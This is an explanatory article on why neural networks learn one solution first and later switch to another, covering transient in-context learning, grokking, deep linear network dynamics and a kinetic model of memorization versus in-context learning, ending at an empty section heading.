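# Fast-learned and eventually preferred solutions in neural network training

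## What does it mean for a network to learn one solution first and end with another?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training tunes until the outputs fit a set of examples. Usually many settings of the weights fit the examples about equally well, and some of them compute the answers in different ways. One network may store the answer to each example separately, while another computes a rule that covers them all. A single network may also use one method for thousands or millions of training steps and later switch to another, while its performance on the training data barely changes. Researchers have studied such changes mostly in small networks trained on artificial tasks, where they can test for each method separately.

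*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a small example using addition modulo 5, in which the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 5. Suppose the training data contain three of the 25 possible sums, and 2 + 4 is not among them. A lookup table holding the three answers and a predictor that computes remainders give identical, correct answers on the training data. The lookup table has no basis for answering 2 + 4, while the predictor correctly answers 1. Both are *solutions*, meaning ways of computing the answer that lower the training loss. The part of a network's weights that carries out a solution is a *subcircuit*. A memorizing solution relies on information stored from particular training examples, while a generalizing solution also gives correct answers on examples outside the training data.

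The training loss measures how far the outputs are from the right answers on the training data. Gradient descent lowers it by repeatedly shifting the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. A network that picks among several answers gives each one a raw score, called a logit. The probability of an answer is the exponential of its logit divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits, and the usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the right answer's probability. Training can therefore still lower the loss after the network gets every training answer correct, by widening the gap between the right answer's logit and the others. With two possible answers, widening the gap from 2 to 5 raises the right answer's probability from 0.88 to 0.993 and lowers the loss from 0.13 to 0.007. So the weights keep changing after training accuracy reaches 100%,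 and a second solution can grow during that time.

Many training runs also use weight decay, a penalty or shrinkage that pulls weights towards zero. In its L2 form, gradient descent minimizes

training loss + (α/2) × (sum of the squared weights),

where α sets the strength of the penalty. This total is the training objective, or just the loss if there is no penalty. A solution is *asymptotically preferred* if it gives the lowest objective when training continues indefinitely. The phrase implies no choice on the network's part; it compares two numbers.

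Both standard cases of a switch come from transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. The only feature of transformers that matters here is attention, an operation that matches the current item in the input against earlier ones and carries information forward from them.

### In-context learning that fades

In-context learning (ICL) means answering from examples in the input, without changing the weights. In-weights learning (IWL) means answering from input-label pairs that training has stored in the weights. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, designed a task that allows both. The network receives eight images of handwritten characters, each followed by a numerical label, and must then label a ninth image, the query. A character keeps the same label throughout training, so the network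 can store the pairing. In "bursty" sequences, the query's character also appears three times among the eight, so the network can instead find a match and copy its label.

Bursty data encouraged ICL, but Chan and colleagues noticed that some of their models later drifted from ICL towards IWL. This happened when the training data also included sequences with no match to copy from. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that some increase in IWL is expected in this case, because a model cannot copy an answer that is not in the sequence.

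Singh and colleagues ruled out that explanation in their own experiment by making every training sequence bursty, so ICL alone was enough to solve the task. Their default network had 12 layers and trained on 1,600 characters, with 20 drawings of each. The earlier work had stopped at 500,000 training steps, before ICL peaked. Singh and colleagues kept the same settings but ran most experiments for 50 million steps.

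Separate tests measured ICL and IWL. In the ICL test, the context contained four drawings of each of two characters, and the experimenters randomly relabelled the characters 0 and 1 for every sequence. Stored labels were therefore useless, and guessing would score 50%. The IWL test used the training labels but left the query's character out of the context, so the network could rely only on stored information, and chance was 1 in 1,600. Accuracy on the ICL test rose, peaked and then declined over the long remainder of the run, while accuracy on the IWL test rose slowly. The training loss kept falling throughout, so a developer tracking only the loss would have missed the decline in ICL.

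Researchers now call this rise and later loss of an ability within one run *transience*. The network could memorize the link between a character and its label, but not whole sequences, because it hardly ever saw the same sequence twice. The task allows roughly 10^27 different training sequences, and the network saw at most 1.6 billion (50 million steps of 32 sequences each).

"Stored labels replace ICL" is a fair short description, but the stored information may work only with some help from the context. In the 2023 experiments, IWL accuracy rose slowly, and it improved when the experimenters put the correct label into the context next to an unrelated image. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) followed this up in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, using a two-layer transformer with only two labelled images per context. At the end of training,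 the network barely beat chance when the correct label was missing from the context, but its accuracy was 98.7% when the label was present, even though it was not reliably paired with the right character. The late solution was therefore a hybrid in which the network used its stored knowledge of which label belongs to which character to choose among the labels in the context.

The fading also occurs without handwritten characters. Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax ≥ Linear*, reproduced it with points on a sphere, where a point's class depends on which of five reference directions is nearest. Normally each context has its own freshly drawn reference directions, so the network has nothing to memorize. Here they restricted training to a fixed number of sets of directions and tested on new ones. With 4, 8 or 16 sets, ICL appeared and then faded. In the run with 16, accuracy on the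 training sets kept improving after accuracy on new sets had begun to fall.

### Grokking

In the other standard case, the solution that works on new items arrives last. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a small two-layer transformer to fill in tables of operations such as division modulo 97. Dividing a by b here means finding the number that, when multiplied by b, leaves remainder a after division by 97. For example, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which leaves remainder 1. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no indication of size or order, so it has to learn any structure from the equations. It trained on half of the division table's 9,312 equations and was tested on the other half to measure generalization.

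Accuracy on the training half was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. The unseen half showed very little sign of generalization until about 100,000 steps, and accuracy on it came close to perfect only near 1 million. Loss on the unseen half rose from about 100 steps to about 100,000 before starting its final decline. Power and colleagues named this late generalization *grokking*. They saw the same pattern on many of their other tables when the training set was close to the smallest from which the network could generalize.

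Most of the paper's experiments used weight decay, a penalty on large weights, but the experimenters turned it off for the division run to show how late generalization can begin. Weight decay therefore cannot be the only cause of the shift to a general rule, although it speeds the shift up considerably.

Singh and colleagues described transience as, in a sense, the opposite of grokking. The contrast is in the usefulness of the final solution, which is narrower in transience and broader in grokking. Both follow the same sequence, in which a *fast solution* governs the output first and a *slow solution* develops later in the same run and takes over. Whether the outcome is welcome depends on which solution generalizes, and the sequence alone does not determine that.

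### A claim in three parts

The 2023 paper left open why in-context learning (ICL) emerges at all if it is not asymptotically preferred, why it then fades, and why in-weights learning (IWL) should be preferred when both solve the task. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) offered an answer with three parts, which recur in varying forms across this literature. The solutions grow at different rates, so one of them governs the output early. The slower one eventually gives a lower objective. Some mechanism also removes the early solution. In Nguyen and Reddy's model, that mechanism is regularization, in the form of weight decay on the part of the network that performs ICL.

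The last part is needed because a network could in principle add a new solution and keep the old one. Its score on the ICL test would then stay high however well it had memorized its labels. Why the old solution fades is also the least settled point. Singh and colleagues suspected that subcircuits compete for shared capacity inside the network, and in their experiments weight decay helped ICL to last.

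The other two parts, how quickly a solution is learned and how strongly training eventually favors it, can vary separately. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables. Both tables give correct answers on the training data, but on the test data one is right and the other is confidently wrong. Gradient descent adjusts only how strongly each table contributes to the logits. Each strength is the product of two numbers, and the loss gradient for each number is proportional to the other, so a small starting value makes the product grow slowly. A separate setting determines how large a weight penalty each table incurs for a given contribution.

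When the generalizing table was slow to learn but efficient, the simulation reproduced grokking: test loss stayed high, the generalizing table began to grow noticeably by about step 2,500, and it then replaced the memorizing one. When the generalizing table was both slow and inefficient, it never grew, and the early solution was also the final one. When it was efficient and both tables learned at the same speed, test loss fell along with training loss, with no delay. A switch happens only if the solution learned faster is worse in the long run. The starting values that control learning speed do not enter the objective separately, so changing them alters the order of events but not the lowest attainable objective.

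Varma and colleagues present this constructed example as showing that their ingredients suffice for grokking, but they do not claim that it predicts the course of real runs. Related evidence comes from trained transformers. In their 2025 work, Singh and colleagues changed the data so that the matching image in the context was identical to the query, which makes copying easier and leaves the stored labels as useful as before. The network still learned ICL first, but this time ICL persisted.

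A more recent result suggests that two separate solutions need not be involved. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, studied models that combine a fixed set of functions and so cannot form new subcircuits. The models had to infer a linear relationship from examples in the input, and were trained on a limited pool of relationships. Error on new relationships still fell and then rose again. Turnbull and Simon show mathematically that this happens because the models first learn the simpler components of the memorizing solution, which on their own come close to the generalizing solution. On this reading, early ICL is unfinished memorization. The analysis covers only linear relationships with normally distributed inputs, and it does not fit easily with the handwritten-character experiments, where researchers traced the switch to particular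 parts of the network. But it does show that a rise and fall on a test curve is not by itself proof of two competing subcircuits.

### Reading the crossover time from a curve

The *crossover time* is the training step at which the slow solution replaces the fast one in determining the network's output. Finding it requires a test on which the two solutions give different answers, which training data rarely provide. Singh and colleagues made such a test by swapping labels. If character X had label 24 in training and Y had 25, the context now shows X with 25 and Y with 24, and the query is one of the two characters. When the query is X, a network that copies from the context answers 25, and one that relies on stored labels answers 24. The copied answer counts as correct, so 100% accuracy means pure ICL and 0% means the network relies on stored labels. The crossover is the point where accuracy,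 after peaking, falls back through 50%. It has to be the fall, because an untrained network guessing between the two labels also scores 50%.

In their run, both solutions were present from roughly 3 million to 20 million training sequences, or about 94,000 to 625,000 steps, and the balance between them shifted gradually. The ordinary ICL test, which uses the arbitrary labels 0 and 1, is a poorer guide to the crossover. It shows whether the network can still learn from context when stored labels offer no competing answer, and a network may keep that ability for some time after it has begun to answer with stored labels when they conflict with the context. In one of the 2023 experiments, a comparatively short run with 12,800 characters, accuracy on the swapped-label test was already declining while the ordinary ICL test showed no visible drop.

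For grokking, accuracy on unseen examples also distinguishes the two solutions, since a memorizing solution does badly on them and a general rule does well. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small transformers on modular division. For each run, they recorded the first epoch (one pass through the training data) with at least 99% accuracy on the training examples and the first with at least 98% on the unseen ones. The delay is the difference between the two, which they set to zero if generalization came first or at the same time. The delay was zero in some of their networks, so a task that can produce grokking does not always do so.

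The crossover time counts from the start of training, so it differs from the delay. A 98% threshold also marks a point closer to the end of the switch than to its beginning. In the original division run, the first signs of generalization appeared at about 100,000 steps and accuracy was near-perfect at about 1 million, so two researchers who chose different thresholds could read crossover times from the same curve that differ by almost a factor of ten.

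## Why are some solutions learned faster than others?

Many solutions depend on several weights that only work together, like the paired numbers in Varma and colleagues' simulation. Each weight's gradient is small while the others are close to zero, so the weights grow slowly at first, then faster as they increase one another's gradients. The smallest example has two weights and can be solved exactly.

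### The two-weight model

Suppose the output of a network is the product of two weights, u = ab, and the right answer is a positive number s. The loss is (s − ab)²/2. In the limit of very small training steps, known as gradient flow, a changes at the rate b(s − ab) and b at the rate a(s − ab). By the product rule, u changes at the rate (a² + b²)(s − u). If the two weights start out equal they stay equal, because the equations treat them alike. Then a² + b² is simply 2u, and

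du/dt = 2u(s − u).

Early on, u is tiny and s − u is close to s, so u grows exponentially at the rate 2s. Later the remaining error s − u shrinks and growth levels off. The result is an S-shaped curve,

u(t) = s / (1 + ((s − u₀)/u₀) e^(−2st)),

where u₀ is the starting value. The output reaches half its final strength when the second term in the denominator equals 1, which happens at

t = ln((s − u₀)/u₀) / (2s).

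Suppose two such pairs of weights both start at u₀ = 0.001, so that each weight is about 0.032. The pair with s = 3 reaches half strength after ln(2999)/6, or about 1.33, units of time, and the pair with s = 1 after ln(999)/2, or about 3.45. When the stronger pair is at half its target, the weaker one has reached only 1.4% of its own.

Larger targets are learned faster because the weights are multiplied together. A single weight u trained to reach s would change at a rate of s − u, so starting from near zero it would get halfway in about 0.69 units of time whether s was 1 or 3. A larger s would produce a larger gradient, but the weight would also have further to go. In the product, a larger s raises the rate of exponential growth, which shortens the slow period at the start.

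### Patterns in deep linear networks

The same equation describes some much larger networks. A deep linear network multiplies its input by several weight matrices in turn, with no nonlinear step between them. It can compute only what a single matrix could, but it trains differently. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) showed that, under certain conditions, the training of a network with two weight matrices splits into independent copies of the two-weight problem.

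The split starts from the correlations between inputs and desired outputs. The singular value decomposition expresses the table of correlations as a sum of patterns called modes. Each mode links one combination of inputs to one combination of outputs and has a strength s, its singular value. For example, if the inputs are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, and the outputs are properties such as "can move" and "can fly", one mode separates animals from plants, and weaker ones separate the bird from the fish and the flower from the tree. In the network, each mode has one effective weight from the input and another to the output, which correspond to a and b. Learning a mode takes a time proportional to 1/s, apart from a logarithmic factor.

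The solution is exact only if the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the initial weights keep the modes from interacting, and a = b in each mode. Saxe and colleagues also simulated training from ordinary small random weights, using 32 input patterns with 1,000 output features each. The solution fitted the learning curves reasonably well, even in a network with a nonlinear function in its hidden layer, although they warned that this agreement probably depends on the problem. In the simulations of *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026), a network trained by gradient descent on small random batches of data still learned five modes from strongest to weakest, but took longer to learn them.

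In data with a hierarchy of categories, broad distinctions account for more of the variation than fine ones and so have larger singular values. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) used this in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* to explain why networks separate animals from plants before they separate birds from fish. A network with a single weight matrix learns all these distinctions at nearly the same time.

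### How small starting weights widen the gaps

The starting value u₀ affects the wait before a solution appears, but has no effect on how long the visible rise takes. In the two-weight model, going from 10% to 90% of full strength takes ln(81)/(2s), or 0.73 units for s = 3 and 2.2 units for s = 1, wherever the weights began. The time to half strength grows with the logarithm of 1/u₀, and it grows faster for the weaker target:

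| Starting value u₀ | Half strength, s = 3 | Half strength, s = 1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 1.10 | 0.54 |
| 0.001 | 1.33 | 3.45 | 2.12 |
| 0.000001 | 2.49 | 6.91 | 4.42 |

With larger starting weights, the two curves overlap for much of their rise. With very small starting weights, the first curve has almost finished rising before the second becomes visible, and the loss falls in steps separated by long flat stretches.

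*Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) states the limiting form of this as a theorem. If ρ measures the size of the initial weights, a mode of strength σ appears at about time log(1/ρ)/(2σ). Between appearances, the network computes only the modes it has learned so far and stays near a saddle point of the loss, where the gradient is zero but some directions still lead downhill. The time spent near saddles grows in proportion to log(1/ρ), while the time taken to move between them does not depend on ρ.

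Researchers have proved that training follows this step-by-step course, called saddle-to-saddle dynamics, in linear networks and in two-layer nonlinear networks with particular kinds of training data. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) lists these cases and describes the full course of training in deeper networks as an open problem. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) adds that this account applies most directly to early learning and to simple settings. In larger networks, the clean steps mix with effects that involve many noisy directions at once.

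### Solutions with many parts, and weak signals

A solution may have several parts that must all work before any of them helps. For example, to copy a label from the context, the network must both find the matching item and carry its label forward. Extending the product to D weights gives a rough idea of how much this slows learning. Suppose the output is a₁a₂…a_D, the target is 1 and every weight starts at 0.1. Each weight grows in proportion to the product of all the others, which starts at 0.1 for two weights and 0.001 for four. The output reaches half its target after 0.59 units of time with one weight, 2.3 with two, 9.1 with three and about 50 with four.

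Products of three or more weights are also more sensitive to the starting values. When D is greater than 2 and the starting weight a₀ is small, the waiting time is roughly

1 / ((D − 2) s a₀^(D−2)).

Halving the starting weights from 0.1 to 0.05 lengthens the wait from 2.3 to only 3.0 for two weights, but from about 50 to about 200 for four. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) likewise reports that, in deep linear networks with uniformly small starting weights, the time to leave the neighbourhood of zero grows logarithmically as those weights shrink if there are two weight matrices, and as a power law if there are more.

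The delay comes from the small initial product of the weights, and depth alone does not necessarily cause a delay. In their 2013 experiments, Saxe and colleagues trained linear networks with 3 to 100 layers to recognize handwritten digits. They started every network with the same product, 0.001, and tuned the learning rate for each depth. Learning time levelled off as depth increased. The effective weights in the deepest networks had to start at about 0.93 to give this product, compared with 0.03 in the shallowest, so each weight in the deepest networks received a useful gradient from the beginning.

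High dimension has a similar effect to small weights. If part of the solution is a list of 100 numbers that must point in a particular direction, a random starting list typically has an overlap of only about 0.1 with that direction. Two such parts start with a joint overlap of around 0.01, and most of their initial size contributes nothing to the right answer.

A weak training signal also slows the learning of a solution. If a pattern matters in only a fraction p of the training examples and the others give its weights no gradient, the average gradient is p times as large. The equation becomes du/dt = 2pu(s − u), and every stage takes 1/p times as long. A pattern with s = 3 that matters in one example out of ten reaches half strength after about 13.3 units of time, well after a pattern with s = 1 that matters in every example. The order of learning therefore depends on the number of parts,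 the starting weights, the frequency of useful examples and how much each solution could eventually lower the loss.

### An order of learning without displacement

None of these delays makes an early solution disappear. Put the modes with strengths 3 and 1 into the same linear network, and the loss is

(3 − u₁)²/2 + (1 − u₂)²/2.

The loss starts close to 5, drops to about 0.5 when the network has learned the stronger mode, and reaches zero after it learns the weaker one. The equation for u₁ does not contain u₂, so the first mode stays at full strength while the second grows.

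Limiting the network's size does not produce a switch here either, because the stronger mode, which the network learns fastest, is also the asymptotically preferred one. If the hidden layer has room for only one of the two modes, the stronger one is the only stable outcome, as Saxe and colleagues explain for the general case. Leaving out the stronger mode would add 3²/2 = 4.5 to the loss, while leaving out the weaker one would add 0.5.

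A particular prediction can still rise and then fall. In their 2018 example, Saxe and colleagues tracked a linear network's prediction that a salmon can fly. The prediction first grew because the network had learned what the animals have in common but could not yet distinguish the fish from the bird. It fell once the bird–fish mode developed. This mode subtracted from the combined output of the earlier modes, which remained in place throughout, so the curve looks like transience even though the network lost no solution.

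The cases from the previous section differ from separate modes in one respect: both solutions give the same right answers on the training data. A small change to the model covers this. Let two pairs of weights contribute v₁ and v₂ to a single output with target 1, so that the loss is (1 − v₁ − v₂)²/2, and let the second pair's product pass through a fixed multiplier of one third before it reaches the output. The equations become

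dv₁/dt = 2v₁(1 − v₁ − v₂)

dv₂/dt = (2/3)v₂(1 − v₁ − v₂).

If both contributions start at 0.001, training ends with v₁ at about 0.99 and v₂ at about 0.01, because the fast pair removes the error that drives the slow pair's growth. Neither contribution shrinks, since both rates are positive until the error reaches zero. Under cross-entropy, some error always remains, so the slow contribution can keep growing, but the same gradient also strengthens the fast one. The early solution shrinks only if something else reduces it, such as weight decay or competition for shared weights.

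### Feature learning and overfitting

In a network with a nonlinear hidden layer, training can separate into a fast and a slow stage and also undo part of what the network learned in the first. Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, studied a network that computes

f(x) = (1/m) Σ aᵢ σ(wᵢ · x).

The input x is a list of d numbers. Each of the m hidden neurons computes a weighted sum of them, wᵢ · x, and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ. Each result is multiplied by an output weight aᵢ, and the network's output is the average of these products. Training keeps each weight vector wᵢ at length 1, so only its direction can change.

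The inputs have independent, normally distributed entries, and in the main case the correct output depends on only one hidden direction in the d-dimensional input space. The labels contain random noise. To learn the feature, the neurons must turn towards the hidden direction. Their alignment v is 1 if they point along it and 0 if perpendicular to it. Gradient flow lowers the squared error on a fixed set of n examples, with no penalty on the weights, so the network can reduce its training error further by memorizing the noise.

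Dynamical mean field theory, a method from statistical physics, tracks a few summary quantities because following every weight in a large network is impractical. These quantities are the output weights, the alignment with the hidden direction, and the overlaps between the neurons' weights at different times. As n and d grow in a fixed ratio, random differences between runs average out, and a closed set of equations determines the summary quantities. The equations contain integrals over the past because training reuses the same examples, so the network's current errors depend on earlier updates made on them. Solving the equations gives the training error and the test error (the error on new data) throughout training.

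Montanari and Urbani then let the width m increase while holding α = n/(md) fixed, which keeps the number of examples per first-layer weight constant. All output weights start at the same value, one that does not depend on m. Training then passes through the following stages:

| Training time | Output weights | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | Order 1 | Training and test error fall together |
| Well above 1, well below m | Growing, still far below √m | Training error falls slowly and test error stays roughly constant |
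| Order m and beyond | Order √m | Training error goes to zero and test error rises |

In the first stage, the neurons turn towards the hidden direction. When the network's nonlinear function matches the one that generated the labels and has a suitable linear part, the alignment approaches 1 and the test error falls to the noise level, the lowest any predictor could achieve.

Memorizing noise takes longer because it needs much larger output weights. The noise in the labels is unrelated to the inputs, and a network with bounded output weights can fit less and less of it as the data set and the width grow together. Peter Bartlett's 1996 theorem implies that the average output weight must reach at least order √m before the network can fit the noise completely. When Montanari and Urbani trained the network on noise alone, its output weights grew roughly as t/√m once t was well beyond √m. The weights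 reached order √m when t was of order m, and the training error hardly moved until then.

The time scale depends on m only under the stated condition that the data grow with the network. In the comparison with real networks, d was 200 and α was 0.3, so a network with 100 neurons would have 6,000 examples and one with 1,000 neurons would have 60,000. Feature learning would take about the same time in both, while overfitting would start roughly ten times later in the larger one. Because m equals n/(αd), the overfitting time is also proportional to n/d, the number of examples per input dimension. The result does not cover widening a network without changing the data set. For that case, Montanari and Urbani found that a network can fit pure noise without any growth in its output weights if n/d is below a threshold, which in their example was about 1.18 for very wide networks.

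Small starting weights matter here too. If the output weights start at order √m, the network first learns only the best linear approximation to the target, within a time of order 1/m. If these weights are also above a certain threshold, the network then fits the noise in a time of order 1, while the output weights change little. Feature learning then has no separate stage, and the test error is higher than that of the small-weight network before it overfits.

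### What is proved and what is computed

To derive the stages above, Montanari and Urbani approximated the network's error on each example, which is a random function of the weights, by a Gaussian random function with the same mean and covariance. The mean field equations are exact for this Gaussian function when n and d are very large, and they also agreed well with simulations of actual two-layer networks trained by stochastic gradient descent. The behaviour at times of order m comes from numerical solutions at several widths and an expansion for large m, but the range of widths was too small to determine exactly how long the last stage lasts.

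Two theorems apply to the real network without the Gaussian step. For networks with a smooth, bounded σ, the first shows that an output weight cannot grow faster than linearly in time, so the gap between test and training error stays small as long as t is far below m^(1/4). The second shows that the network follows the feature-learning equations up to a time of order (log m)^(1/3). These results prove that overfitting comes later and later as the network and data grow, but they leave a wide range of times undecided. For a width of 10,000, m^(1/4) is 10, whereas the calculated time scale is 10,000. Neither theorem proves that the network later loses the feature.

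A much smaller network can go through a similar order of events. *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons* (2026) simulates a very small network for 2 million steps on 100 data points. The network spent some time on a plateau, came close to the best achievable fit, and much later moved to a solution that overfitted. Early training was nearly identical with and without noise in the labels, which suggests that the network learned the noise only later in the run.

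### Feature unlearning

During the overfitting stage, the neurons also turn away from the hidden direction, which Montanari and Urbani call feature unlearning. In their solutions, the output weights rise to order √m, where m is the network's width, while the alignment drops to order 1/√m, and the product of the two stays close to 1. At a width of 10,000, the output weights would be around 100 and the alignment around 0.01.

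When the product av stays constant, the network preserves the linear part of the target but loses the rest. Its match to the linear part is proportional to av, which remains near 1, while its match to a quadratic part is proportional to av², which is only 0.01 at these values. The test error therefore rises to that of a kernel method, which compares inputs using a similarity measure fixed in advance and so never learns which direction matters.

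Here the network actually loses an early solution, and slow growth of the output weights alone does not explain the loss. The neurons' input weights have a fixed length, so any component they gain in other directions reduces their alignment with the hidden direction. Both solutions use the same neurons, whereas the two-weight model has a separate pair of weights for each solution.

Unlearning can happen without memorized noise. Imai, Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2026), in *Dichotomy of Feature Learning and Unlearning*, studied almost the same network but drew fresh examples at every step, so the network had no fixed set of noisy labels to memorize. In the limit of infinite width, two equations describe the training, one for the alignment, which changes quickly, and one for the output weights, which change slowly. After a fast initial rise, the alignment follows the output weights along a curve,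 and the direction they move along it determines whether the network keeps the feature.

Unlearning can occur when the network's nonlinear function has a low-order term that the target lacks or that has the opposite sign in the target. For example, if the linear terms agree but the quadratic terms have opposite signs, neurons that all point in the hidden direction produce an unwanted quadratic output. If the neurons spread out while their output weights grow, their linear contributions still add up to the right amount and the quadratic output shrinks. Imai and colleagues prove that in this case the alignment falls to zero if the output weights start above a threshold, assuming that the two time scales are fully separate. In their simulations of finite networks with 500 and 1,000 neurons, alignment also declined gradually as the output weights grew.

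The test loss keeps falling during this kind of unlearning, whereas it rises when the network memorizes noise. The alignment also declines very gradually. In the quadratic example, it eventually shrinks in proportion to t^(−1/3), so the total training time must grow eightfold for the alignment to halve.

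## How does a race between memorizing and generalizing unfold?

Two solutions that contribute to the same output compete to reduce the same error, like the two pairs of weights in the previous section. Nguyen and Reddy analyzed this competition in a small transformer that can use either IWL or ICL. Their model gives a formula for how long ICL takes to form and predicts how many distinct items the training data must contain for ICL to form at all.

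### The task and the network

The task is a simpler version of one that Chan and colleagues built from handwritten characters. Before training, Nguyen and Reddy generate K items, each a list of 63 random numbers with a random label, +1 or −1. K, the number of items to memorize, is the task diversity. A training sequence shows N labelled items from this pool, normally 100, followed by a target item without its label. The target is always a copy of one of the N items, and labels never change during training, so either solution works.

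As in the earlier experiments, the ICL test uses pairings that the network cannot have stored, and the IWL test leaves the target's copy out of the context. Here, the ICL pairings use new items. Guessing scores 50% on both tests.

The network has one attention layer followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a stack of layers without attention. It memorized the labels and never acquired ICL when K was far below about 10,000. When K was far above that, it acquired ICL and showed no sign of memorizing the labels. Accuracy on the ICL test stayed near 50% for a long time before jumping to almost 100%.

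Nguyen and Reddy argue that this threshold comes from a kinetic competition, in which the network above the threshold takes longer to store the labels than to form ICL. A capacity constraint would also explain the threshold, since a network with no room for 10,000 labels has to find another method, but they argue that the network does have room.

### Two parts that add their logits

In the transformer, the MLP processes the output of the attention layer, which makes the two solutions hard to separate. Nguyen and Reddy therefore defined a simpler "minimal model" with two separate parts. The memorizing part is an MLP that receives only the target item, and the attention part reads the labels in the context. Each part produces a logit. The model adds the two logits to get z and gives the label +1 a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

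The attention part has just two adjustable numbers, β and w. The first, β, sets how strongly attention favours items that resemble the target. Long random lists hardly overlap, so the similarity is about 1 for the copy and about 0 for everything else. The copy then receives a share

e^β / (e^β + N − 1)

of the attention, and the other items split the rest equally. With 100 items, the copy's share is 1% at β = 0, 60% at β = 5 and more than 99% at β = 10. The second number, w, sets how strongly the labels affect the answer: the attention logit is w times the attention-weighted average of the labels. ICL requires both numbers to be large.

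Nguyen and Reddy call this a phenomenological model and stress that they did not derive it from the transformer. They assumed that the two parts work independently and that the growth of ICL can be described by two numbers. Simulations of the model reproduced the sharp threshold in K, the sudden appearance of ICL and, with weight decay, its later fading.

### How two additive parts come to compete

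With cross-entropy loss, the gradient on the total logit has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct label. Because the two logits are added, this factor scales the updates to both parts. Early in training the attention part contributes almost nothing, so p depends only on the MLP. The average of 1 − p over the K items, called c₁, then measures how much of the error memorization has not yet removed. It starts at about 1/2, when the MLP's predictions are at chance, and falls towards 0 as the MLP memorizes the labels.

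The growth of w also depends on how much the labels in the context help. While attention is still spread widely, the copy's label has a weight of about e^β/N. Each of the other labels is as likely to be wrong as right, so they cancel on average, but they add random noise, and a larger w amplifies it. Combining the two effects gives

dw/dt = (c₁/N)(e^β − c₂w),

where c₂ reflects the cost of the noise. It starts at about 1/2 and approaches 1 as the MLP memorizes. Raising β increases the weight on the copy's label, which helps in proportion to w:

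dβ/dt = (c₁/N) w e^β.

The two numbers reinforce each other, like the paired weights in the two-weight model. Unlike those weights, w begins to grow even if both numbers start at zero, because attention spread over the whole context still includes the copy.

Memorization slows the growth of β and w by lowering c₁, which multiplies both growth rates, though it takes no weights away from the attention part. Once the MLP gives the right label an average probability of 0.99, c₁ is 0.01, and β and w grow about 50 times more slowly than they would have at the same values at the start. If the MLP memorizes every label perfectly before ICL has formed, ICL never forms.

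At first, the MLP's memorization slows ICL, but ICL doesn't slow memorization, because the attention logit is too small to change p noticeably. Once ICL has formed, copying gives nearly every target the right label, and memorization slows to about e^(−w) times its earlier rate. At w = 5, it is roughly 150 times slower.

### How long ICL takes to form

The noise term is small early on, and leaving it out makes the equations solvable. Dividing the second equation by the first gives dβ/dw = w. If w starts at zero and β at β₀, then β = β₀ + w²/2, and the first equation becomes

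dw/dt = (c₁/N) e^(β₀ + w²/2).

Growth speeds up so sharply that w would reach infinity in a finite time. Moving the terms in w to one side and integrating from zero to infinity gives

∫ e^(−w²/2) dw = √(π/2) = (e^(β₀)/N) ∫ c₁ dt.

If there are too many items for the MLP to make any progress, c₁ stays at 1/2, and the formation time is

t_ICL ≈ N √(2π) e^(−β₀).

With N = 100 and β₀ = 0, this is about 251 units of time. The theory does not specify how many training steps make up one unit, so it predicts the ratios between formation times but not the number of steps. Solving the equations numerically with the noise term and with c₁ and c₂ held at 1/2 gives a time about 10% longer.

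In reality w stays finite, because the equations hold only while e^β is much smaller than N. This hardly affects the time estimate. In the simplified equation, 95% of that time passes before w reaches 2, when the copy still receives only about 7% of the attention. ICL therefore seems to appear suddenly, although w and β have been growing since training began.

The formation time is proportional to N because the copy's initial share of the attention is 1/N. The time also depends exponentially on β₀, so a network that starts at β₀ = −0.5 takes about 2.7 times as long as one that starts at 0.5. If random initialization gives β₀ a bell-shaped distribution, the formation times have a long tail of slow runs.

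### The memorization time and the threshold

When the MLP is memorizing at the same time, c₁ falls during the wait. To account for this, Nguyen and Reddy define

I_K(t) = 2 ∫ c₁ dt,

where the integral runs from the start of training to time t. I_K keeps pace with ordinary time while the MLP is guessing, slows down as it memorizes, and stops once it has memorized everything. Its final value, I_K(∞), therefore measures the memorization time. For example, if the MLP guessed until time 300 and then suddenly knew every label, I_K(∞) would be 300. ICL that needs 251 units would form, but ICL that needs 400 would not.

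In general, ICL forms if

N √(2π) e^(−β₀) < I_K(∞).

If the MLP can never memorize all the labels, I_K grows without limit and ICL always forms eventually. Nguyen and Reddy call this the capacity-constrained case. To test whether it applied to their network, they trained the same kind of MLP by itself to memorize between 500 and 50,000 items. I_K(∞) was finite across this range, which includes the observed threshold of about 10,000, so a lack of capacity does not explain the threshold.

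These measurements also showed that I_K(∞) grows roughly as K^0.7. Doubling the number of items multiplies the memorization time by 2^0.7, or about 1.6. The threshold K* is the value of K at which memorization and ICL take equally long:

K* ∝ N^(1/0.7) e^(−β₀/0.7).

If N doubles, ICL takes twice as long to form. For memorization to take twice as long too, K must increase by a factor of 2^(1/0.7), or about 2.7. So if a network's threshold is 10,000 items at N = 100, it should be about 27,000 at N = 200.

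Above K*, ICL is the fast solution and memorization the slow one. Below K*, the network memorizes first and stays with that solution.

### Tests on the full transformer

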